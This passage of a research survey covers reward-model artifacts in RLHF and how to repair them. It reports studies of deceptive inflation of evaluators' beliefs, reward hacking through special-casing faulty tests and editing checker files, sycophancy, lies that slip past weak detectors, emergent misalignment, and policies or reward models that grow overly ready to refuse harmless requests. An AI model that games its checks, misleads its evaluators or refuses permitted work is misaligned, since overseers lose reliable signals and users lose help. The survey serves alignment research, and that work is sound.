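Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the labeller overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so appears to do better than that policy. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the labeller won't underestimate its work. For example, successful installations of another package, NumPy, normally leave nothing in the log. If the labeller tends to assume that an empty log means the step was skipped, the agent learns to print a long report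 that the labeller would rather not read. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same log. If a policy scores highest under RLHF but isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't tie with it under RLHF, then the top-scoring policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result extends to DPO.

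Lang and colleagues then ask what developers could recover if they knew the labeller's beliefs exactly. Let G be the true return, meaning the total value of each possible sequence of events, and let B be a table of the labeller's beliefs about those sequences given each log. The labels depend on G only through B·G, the expected values. If some change to G makes no difference to B·G, the labels can't reveal it. The labels determine G, up to a constant, exactly when

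ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The first set, ker B, contains the changes that cancel out under every belief the labeller might form. The second, im Γ, contains the returns that are sums of rewards for individual states. The condition is that zero is the only change in both sets.

The condition fails for CUDA, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. If the labeller considers the two cases equally likely, valuing both at 6 produces the same labels as valuing the installation at 0 with messages on and 12 with them off. Even with a perfect model of the labeller, developers couldn't rule out a reward that gives 12 points for turning the messages off. The condition holds for NumPy, because the only change in values that would cancel out in the labels can't come from rewards for individual states.

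When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. In four toy cases with a simulated labeller, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the labeller's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the condition had failed there too.

Nobody could write down a real labeller's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about a smaller set of features. A developer who knew that the robot hand's evaluators believed it was grasping the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position. The developer can recover the return if the labeller's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features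 that can occur. The model of the labeller needn't be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models but have not tested this.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Lang and colleagues' methods need a model of the judge. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, instead try to remove the artifact from the representation of the text before fitting a score. They assume that each prompt and answer arises from hidden factors, some genuine and some spurious. They prove that the genuine factors are identifiable under certain conditions, meaning that a method can recover all the information in them, though perhaps on a different scale or in a different arrangement.

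One theorem covers artifacts that developers can measure, such as length. For it to apply, the text and the hidden factors must determine each other, and the spurious factors must vary enough with the measurement. Two different measured values can suffice.

The theorem's weak point is that it defines a factor as "genuine" if it is statistically independent of the measured artifact. But artifacts usually cause trouble because they are correlated with quality. If better answers tend to be longer, quality is not independent of length, so it is spurious under this definition. The theorem then guarantees recovery of whatever is unrelated to length, which could exclude much of what the developers wanted.

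Another theorem covers artifacts that nobody has identified. It shows that the factors shared by several labellers can be recovered if each labeller judges by a weighted sum of some of the factors and their weights vary enough. For example, if one labeller responds to accuracy, relevance and length, and another to accuracy, relevance and politeness, the recovered factors are accuracy and relevance.

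These shared factors are the genuine ones only if every labeller cares about every genuine factor and no artifact influences every labeller. The theorem therefore works well against personal quirks, but it offers little protection against artifacts of the setting, because labellers usually share the setting. If they all use a tool that displays lists neatly, lists will look like a genuine factor. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that an artifact everyone responds to is indistinguishable from a true cause. And if only expert labellers notice security flaws, the method would discard security as a factor.

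The experiments test only the theorem about measured artifacts. On artificial data built to match its assumptions, the recovered factors and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. In a test with planted sycophancy, accuracy in the worst condition was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

### What can supply the missing information

The most direct remedy is to add bullets to some of the worse answers and ask people to judge the pairs. This intervention deliberately produces the informative 50 pairs. Assigning pairs to labellers at random prevents the confusion between bullets and programmers. But an intervention gives information only about features that someone thought to vary.

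Collecting labels in several settings can help with features nobody listed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves an identification result for environments that change only the spurious factors and leave the link between the genuine factors and the reward unchanged. For example, the same people could label similar answers in a second tool that displays lists as plain text. The condition would fail if the second tool came with new labellers who had different tastes. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward by hand for each environment, and the method treats all of these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. This was less work for the designers and led to better performance.

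Developers can also ask labellers to explain their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), these explanations help a reward model separate relevant features from spurious ones in robot tasks. The method improved with more comparisons, while standard methods soon stopped improving because the extra comparisons reinforced their reliance on the spurious features.

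A broader option is to write the intent down and train the model on it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them. The fine-tuning data left open which values the models should learn, so two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification discussed in their documents.

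Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a limit to this approach. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice. A model first trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the motives later conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the choice favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, however, the model endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

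The calculation with 50 pairs makes this less surprising. Only the 164 examples distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. A statement of intent can thus fill a gap in the labels, but it may do little when a few labels favour the artifact. The documents also only partly made up for missing examples. In the largest model, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% for two rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated.

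### When the intent is unsettled

Bullets and length are often both a real reason to prefer an answer and an artifact of the setting, though the discussion so far treats them as one or the other. A short answer is better on a smartwatch but may be worse on a desktop. An informal tone can be welcome in a chat about films but jarring in a reply about a bereavement.

Part of this objection has a technical answer. The weight b can depend on the context x:

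r = a·q + b(x)·z

But the data must then separate quality from the artifact within each context. If the 50 informative pairs all come from desktop users, they contain no information about watches. If they are spread evenly over 20 contexts, each context gets only two or three. Developers can assume that similar contexts have similar weights, but the labels don't test that assumption either.

People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which is the deeper part of the objection. Armstrong argues that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste. He and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and that even one person's judgements change with the order of the questions. There may be no fact about whether a labeller's liking for bullets belongs in b or in c.

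The distinction is still useful because many cases are clear. Nobody working on the robot wanted its hand to block the camera. In disputed cases, developers have to decide whether a preference should count, and for whom. OpenAI made such a decision when it put users' long-term satisfaction ahead of their thumbs-up ratings, and it could not have settled the question by analyzing the ratings.

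## Repairing the reward model

To repair a reward model, developers have to add information that the preference labels lack. If they know that labellers favoured bulleted lists, they can train the reward model to ignore lists. If they suspect an artifact but can't identify it, they need a more general rule, such as requiring a good answer to fit its prompt. Both approaches have raised benchmark scores. Whether they improve the policy is less certain, because training can push the policy towards a different artifact once the first no longer increases the reward.

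### Artifacts with a name

The most direct repair is counterfactual data augmentation. Developers take ordinary answers, have a language model exaggerate the suspect feature, and add training pairs that mark the exaggerated version as worse. These pairs serve the same purpose as the 50 unusual pairs in the calculation about bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models this way after measuring how strongly the models favored features such as jargon and vagueness. The models' average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

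The gap halved, but disagreement about individual pairs fell by only about a sixth. The models had mostly learned how often people like such features, and learned much less about when they like them. Whoever builds the training pairs also has to decide which version should lose. People usually preferred the version with more structure, so pairs in which lists always lost would introduce a new error by training the reward model to penalize lists.

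Wu and colleagues' *reWordBench* proposes paraphrase regularization, which requires developers to assume only that a paraphrase is about as good as the original. During training, they add a penalty that grows with the gap between the reward model's scores for an answer and for its paraphrase. On one set of chat questions, transforming the text lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 15.3 points and a regularized model's by 7.9 points. Regularization also reduced accuracy somewhat on the original benchmark.

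Developers can also leave the training alone and edit the finished model. Fein and colleagues do this with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. For length, they collect verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and record the reward model's last internal state, a long list of numbers, for each answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove the part of every new state h that lies along p:

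h′ = h − (p·h) p

Suppose a verbose answer has a value of 3 along this direction, a concise one has a value of 1, and the reward model adds 0.4 points per unit. The verbose answer gets a bonus of 0.8 points over the concise one, and the edit removes it. The edit doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how the bonus depends on the word count.

The edit reduced the biases about length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer. The results for doubt are the most encouraging. After the edit, a reward model still preferred the direct version of an answer to the hedged one when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but preferred the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. The edit seems to have removed a general bias against hedging while leaving the model's own uncertainty intact. The method had little effect on sycophancy or the preference for particular models'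 writing styles, probably because no single direction captures them.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a finer edit with sparse autoencoders. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and then strip the formatting out. They looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions than in the plain ones. To score an answer, they set the ten features that best fit this pattern to zero and rebuild the reward model's internal state from the remaining features. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers of the network.

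Their main test was RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares right and wrong answers in different styles. In the easy version the right answer has the richer formatting, in the normal version both have the same, and in the hard version the wrong answer has the richer formatting. These are the average accuracies for six reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
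| With SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| With the average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

A model that ignored formatting would do equally well on the easy and hard versions. SteerRM narrowed the gap from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the bias remained. It also lowered scores on the normal version by about one point, with a small drop in all six models.

The last row shows a cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the internal state. Two of the six models then got only about 20% right on the easy version and 81% on the hard one, so they now preferred plain text. Accuracy on the normal version was near chance, which suggests the subtraction also removed much of what the models used to judge content. SteerRM can also overshoot. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model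 and switched them off in another, Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard version but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy one.

### Artifacts nobody has named

An answer about taxes keeps its bulleted list when it is paired with a different prompt, but it is useful only if that prompt is about taxes. RRM, a method that Liu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, uses this difference by giving prompts two answers, one or both of which come from other prompts. If one of the answers belongs to the prompt, it wins, and if neither does, the pair counts as a tie.

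Suppose that in the original data a bulleted answer about taxes beat one written in paragraphs. RRM pairs both answers with a question about asthma, where they are equally useless, and labels them a tie. In the earlier formula, r = a·q + b·z, the quality q is now zero for both answers, so their scores differ only by b, the bonus for bullets. Tied answers should have equal scores, so training pushes b towards zero, even though nobody specified bullets as a bias to remove.

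The argument works only if the bonus is the same under every prompt. A neural network could learn to reward bullets only in on-topic answers and still fit the original pairs, the mismatched pairs and the ties. The ties also discourage the model from rewarding real virtues that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear grammar.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 published repairs, including RRM. Training a policy on RRM's scores raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, from 33.5% to 52.5%. The answers also became shorter. But the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

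Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the features that should matter. A language model lists what a good answer needs, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model then trains on the resulting pairs. Developers don't have to name the artifacts, but they have to trust the language model's list. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Crome raised the length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. When choosing among several answers, the repaired reward model also picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than the unrepaired one.

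In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well an answer fits its prompt by trying to infer the prompt from it. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each. A sparse autoencoder reduced each answer to a few active features, and a decoder learned to predict the prompt's embedding from them. Answers to the same prompt differ in style but share a purpose, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. The decoder's squared error, s, is small when a new answer clearly reveals its prompt.

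The researchers then put this error into the usual loss for training a reward model:

−log σ[r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k·(s(chosen) − s(rejected))]

Suppose the total inside the brackets must be 2 to match the labels. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better and the k term is −0.5, the two rewards have to differ by 2.5. If the chosen answer fits worse and the k term is +0.5, they only have to differ by 1.5. The reward model therefore learns to give extra credit for fitting the prompt.

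In tests, the decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It ranked the answer people had chosen above the one they had rejected 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this to suggest that the decoder adds information the labels don't contain. It also means that the decoder can't identify a good answer by itself, and they acknowledge that it may rank false answers highly if they are on topic.

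Refusals are a harder problem because a good reply to a harmful request often declines to do what the prompt asks, so the decoder treats it as off topic. The researchers switched off the extra term for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs. The larger of their two reward models still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% on safety questions, and the smaller fell from 83.2% to 79.1%.

### CausalRM, step by step

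CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is designed to make the reward model separate genuine reasons for a preference from artifacts. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h. An encoder then turns h into two vectors, c for the features that should determine the reward and n for everything else. Several terms in the training objective help the encoder learn which features belong in which vector.

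The first term, L_pref, is the ordinary preference loss, except that the part of the model that computes the reward sees only c.

A second term penalizes the encoder for passing information about the answer on to c. For each answer, the encoder produces a probability distribution over possible values of c, and the term KL(c) measures how far this distribution is from a fixed bell curve. The penalty would be zero if the encoder ignored the answer, and it grows with each detail passed on to c, so details that don't help predict the labels tend to drop out.

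The dropped details need somewhere to go. A decoder d therefore tries to rebuild the original vector from both parts, and the third term is its error:

L_rec = ‖h − d(c, n)‖²

Finally, a second reward predictor, a, tries to guess the label from n alone:

L_adv = −log σ(a(n_chosen) − a(n_rejected))

This predictor trains to make L_adv small, while the encoder trains to make it large. The software achieves this by reversing the sign of the training signal where it passes from the predictor back to the encoder. If the encoder wins, n contains nothing that helps to predict the label. With a similar price on information in n, the encoder minimises

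L_pref + λ₁·KL(c) + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KL(n) − λ₄·L_adv

where each λ sets the weight of a term.

If bullet points don't predict the labels, including them in c adds a penalty without any benefit, so they end up in n. But if they are an artifact, they do predict the labels by definition. Including them in c then lowers L_pref, and the second predictor pushes them out of n. The objective therefore tends to put the artifact in c with the genuine reasons. Only the penalty on information counteracts this, and it applies to genuine reasons too.

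CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with an artifact that predicted which answer was chosen. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to have it. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that penalizes information but has no second vector, lost 4.0 points. The information penalty may therefore explain much of the protection, but the rest has no clear explanation in CausalRM's objective.

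### How one bias can replace another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one artifact from the score can push a policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that had given extra points for triple spaces, and subtracted a penalty from the score for each token in an answer. They did four training runs at each of two penalty strengths and four with no penalty.

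| Measure | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also got more open questions wrong and became more confident. Its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only answer length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems.

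The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and to reward models' tendency to favour confident answers. They did not test whether the policy was exploiting that tendency. Stated confidence rose by only four points, so most of the overconfidence came from the 15-point fall in accuracy. A penalty that simply made the answers worse could have produced similar results, although the steady multiple-choice results are evidence against a general loss of ability. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty is 29% to 52%.

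In another experiment with the same kind of penalty, Miao and colleagues (2025) used different models and found that the policy became too ready to refuse. They showed this with examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simplified case. Suppose the reward model gives one point per unit of length, confidence and quality, and developers remove the point for length. If the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve in each feature, with a spread of 1, the best policy's average for another feature changes by

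−ρ/β

where ρ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting policy's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If longer answers tend to be less confident, the old reward for length was holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The table adapts four cases from Lamparth and colleagues' proof, with β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
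|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | One bias replaces another |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model and the same repair, and differ only in the starting policy. A test that scores a fixed set of answers will therefore give the same result in every case, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Developers have to look at what each policy writes to tell the cases apart.

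Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Penalising length could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, though sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

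### When a correction works only on average

Huang and colleagues proposed a correction that requires no retraining. They plot a reward model's scores against answer length, fit a smooth curve and subtract it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

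But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the correction did much worse. The table gives the average correlation between score and length within a prompt, along with the results of Fein and colleagues' edit:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | After subtracting the curve | After Fein and colleagues' edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
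| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

In three of the four recent models (all except DeBERTa), the correlation was larger after the correction and now favoured short answers. On school mathematics problems, it grew in all four models and favoured long answers.

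Correcting a reward model's scores for length can create a new bias against longer answers. Suppose requests for an email get answers of about 100 words that score 1 point, and requests for an essay get answers of about 500 words that score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either kind of request, but across all the answers the score rises by half a point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation but also takes half a point off an email or essay for every extra 100 words.

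The effects on the selected answers were smaller and mixed. By the length-adjusted win rate, subtracting the curve made two reward models' choices slightly worse and two others' slightly better. In mathematics, the share of correct answers among those AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' edit improved four of the five models on AlpacaEval, but the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, made choices that won 46.2% of comparisons with those it made before the edit. The comparison between the two methods may favour the edit, because Fein and Lamparth developed it and ran Huang and colleagues' correction at one standard setting without tuning it for each model.

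### What would count as a successful repair

To test a repair under Lamparth and colleagues' criteria, developers should optimise against the reward model before and after the repair, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the answers. They need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's preferences. They should also track features the repair did not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The table of correlations shows how much the starting policy matters, so they should repeat the test with one from a different family.

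The spread of the scores also needs checking. If a repair halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training proceeds as if the KL penalty coefficient β had doubled. The policy then changes less, which can make the repair seem to have worked. Testing the repair at partial strength is also useful. If removing half of the length bonus improves the answers but removing all of it makes them worse, the full repair went too far. If no strength helps, length probably carried real information about quality.

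None of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reports enough to meet this standard. The standard is strict because it counts any change in another unwanted feature against a repair, even an improvement. A length correction that also made answers less sycophantic would not qualify as a clean success. No list of features can be complete, so a repair that meets the standard may still have moved the bias to a feature nobody measured.

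### Tests that share the artifact

Some apparent gains and losses may come from the benchmarks. A repair that changes a reward model's formatting preferences can change its score on RewardBench's mathematics questions, where formatting can give away the correct answer, without affecting its ability to judge mathematics. RRM lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions in the original work, but raised it from 82.9% to 91.4% when Lu and colleagues reproduced the method with their own data and base model. For the same reason, the small loss that Wu and colleagues saw on the original benchmark could mean either that paraphrase training damaged the reward model or that the model had stopped using a shortcut that raises benchmark scores.

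Researchers often use the same method to create the data for a repair and for its test. Fein and colleagues had one language model write verbose answers to school mathematics problems, then used them both to find the direction for length and to measure the bias. The direction may therefore partly reflect how that particular model pads an answer. They also checked the edit on other data, which reduces this concern. CausalRM was trained and tested with the same planted phrase, so that result is limited evidence of how well it would handle an artifact that takes many forms.

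CausalRM's length test has the same weakness as the test of the subtracted curve. The researchers grouped chosen answers by length across many prompts and found that the average reward hardly varied between groups. As the example of emails and essays shows, similar averages can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt.

The choice of settings can also make a method look better than it is. Lu and colleagues report their larger reward model's results with the value of k that performed best. It scored 86.8% on RewardBench, compared with 85.9% for RRM at its recommended settings. With the smaller model, RRM scored higher, 75.5% to 74.5%. When the larger reward models picked the best of eight answers, Lu and colleagues' method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the unadjusted rate at 41.0%.

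Those win rates come from a language model's judgements, and such judges can share the reward model's preferences. Adjusting for length doesn't fully solve the problem. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, telling a model to write longer or shorter answers still moved its length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. Mathematics is a firmer test because the answers are known. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the main test problems, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

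The same experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it performs. InfoRM ranked 66.1% of the mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with InfoRM got just 48.0% of the problems right. Accuracy on fixed pairs is still informative, however. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and found that accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

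Independent tests of these repairs are rare, and they don't always agree with the original results. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives a reward model one output that tracks length and another that doesn't, and discards the length output before training the policy. Its developers found that it produced better answers at the same length. When Bu and colleagues repeated the method on different data, its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary one and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter. In a third test, by Kim and colleagues, ODIN's length-adjusted win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for an ordinary reward model. But ODIN also scored below the model they had started from, which had a rate of 17.0%, so the training run may have failed.

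## Changing the training prompts and the visible context

Developers can also leave a flawed reward as it is and change the training prompts. The same rewarded answer can teach different habits depending on the instructions before it. Rewarding a flattering answer to an ordinary question teaches the model to flatter people. If the prompt asks for flattery, rewarding the same answer might teach the model only to follow instructions.

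### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour, and the usual reward scores them. Training then reinforces the highest-scoring answers as if the model had written them under a prompt that permits the misbehaviour.

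Suppose a model writes product descriptions and its grader counts keywords. The developers want readable text, but the grader favours text stuffed with keywords. The model stuffs 10% of its descriptions when the prompt discourages it, 30% when the prompt doesn't mention it and 80% when the prompt invites it. Selecting the answers with the highest scores triples the odds of stuffing. (These numbers are invented.)

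| Prompt for writing | Prompt for training | Model's usual rate under the training prompt | Rate in the selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 30% | 56% |
| Discourages | Discourages | 10% | 25% |
| Invites | Invites | 80% | 92% |
| Discourages | Invites | 80% | 25% |
| Invites | Neutral | 30% | 92% |

Training moves the model's stuffing rate from the value in the third column towards the value in the fourth. If both prompts are the same, stuffing increases. In recontextualization (fourth row), the selected answers contain far less stuffing than the model would normally produce when invited to stuff, so training reduces it. The method works if this reduction carries over to ordinary prompts. Reversing the two prompts, as in the last row, makes the problem worse.

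The researchers' results fit this pattern. In one experiment, each request came with a crude measure of success, such as a keyword or length check. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers per request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. When they used the same prompt for writing and training, the model gamed the measure more often, even if the prompt discouraged gaming. Gaming fell when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt.

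In a programming experiment, the model received three test cases per problem, one of which was always wrong. The reward depended on how many tests a program passed, so a program could get full marks only by making an exception for the wrong one. Ordinary training made such programs more common. The best results came from asking the model for general solutions and then training it on its answers as if the prompt had said to do anything to pass. Azarbal and colleagues also prevented models from learning to overwrite the functions that evaluated their code.

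In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with a reward for both quality and flattery. Recontextualization reduced sycophancy and kept quality about as high as ordinary training did. This setup resembles the problem of labellers who like flattery, except that the researchers put the flaw in the reward themselves.

Another experiment used a reward model trained on preference pairs that favoured lies a weak lie detector had missed. Recontextualization reduced deception, but the team later found that the way they calculated updates had also limited how much the model could change. With that limit in place, randomly chosen replacement prompts reduced deception about as much. The result is therefore poor evidence that the meaning of the prompts mattered, and the team now recommends a different calculation.

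### Inoculation prompting

A simpler method keeps the flawed answers and adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt. Developers remove the request after training. Two teams developed this idea at about the same time, and both used the name *Inoculation Prompting* for the method and the paper (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. A training prompt about capitals had the opposite effect. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the prompt alone determined which habit carried over.

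According to the researchers, a model has less to learn from a trait that the prompt already predicts. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the training answer. If a single score controlled whether the model used Spanish, the push on that score would be 1 − p. If the model would initially use Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction to do so and 95% of the time with one, the instruction would reduce the initial push from 0.99 to 0.05.

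To test the explanation, the team first taught a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as naming Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than naming capitals, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

Two of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues involve artifacts much like those in preference data. In the first, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. All the training reviews that mentioned ambiance had ratings of 3 or 4, and the rest had lower ratings. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test. A training prompt that described the pattern restored most of the accuracy lost because of the artifact, while prompts that named a different feature did much worse.

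In the second, users proposed solutions to math problems, and these solutions were always right in the training data. The model learned to agree with users, even though every label was correct. Training prompts that told the model to treat the solution as correct mostly reduced its agreement with wrong solutions, usually with a small loss of accuracy. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

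Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that best brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, how well a prompt did this correlated with its success, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, a base model learned from programs written only to pass a visible test. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. This is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' explanation, because an instruction the model ignores shouldn't make cheating easier to predict, at least at first. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that prompts often failed to elicit harmful traits. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

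### Results from reinforcement learning

Both teams trained on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so an instruction to misbehave can also produce more misbehaviour for it to learn from.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses the main production result, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts reduced this broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude.

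The prompts limited how far the habit of cheating spread, but the models still cheated on the coding tasks. The prompts are therefore less useful to a developer whose main problem is the cheating itself. The Anthropic team also tried rewriting the prompts after the model had finished its work and then fine-tuning on the results, but this did not prevent the broader misbehaviour.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared inoculation with more direct remedies. Their models had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could also edit the files that defined and checked the problem. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems.

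Inoculation, which here meant telling the model to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning, nearly eliminated cheating after the instruction was removed. But the model solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered. When the researchers instead removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method. Penalties for tampering with the files also preserved the model's abilities better than inoculation. Developers who can identify the bad examples or detect the cheating therefore have better options than changing the prompt.

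### Objections and replies

Changing the prompts can lower performance when the reward is already sound. In a version of the lie-detector experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. The average true reward was 1.90 with ordinary training and 1.71 with recontextualization. One critic concluded that developers shouldn't use the method unless they are sure that training will teach the bad trait.

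The researchers replied, reasonably, that the reward still rose well above its starting value of about 0.9, and that it rose more than it did with a KL penalty strong enough to prevent gaming. Recontextualization protects against flaws in the reward but gives up some of the increase, so developers have to decide how likely such flaws are before they can judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

Recontextualization may also teach a model to disregard instructions, because it trains the model on answers that don't do what the prompt invites. In the lie-detector experiment, every recontextualized prompt told the model to lie, but only about a quarter of the early answers were deceptive. In the sycophancy experiment, the model started with a score of 60.1 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Ordinary training lowered the score to 57.6, and recontextualization lowered it to about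 55.5. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompts on harmless data lowered IFEval scores in one setting and had no effect in another.

The critic who advised against using the method when in doubt also suggested choosing which prompts to change with a classifier that takes little compute. The researchers replied that a classifier may miss the same subtle misbehaviour that the reward misses. A very low threshold for flagging answers might help, but this remains a proposal.

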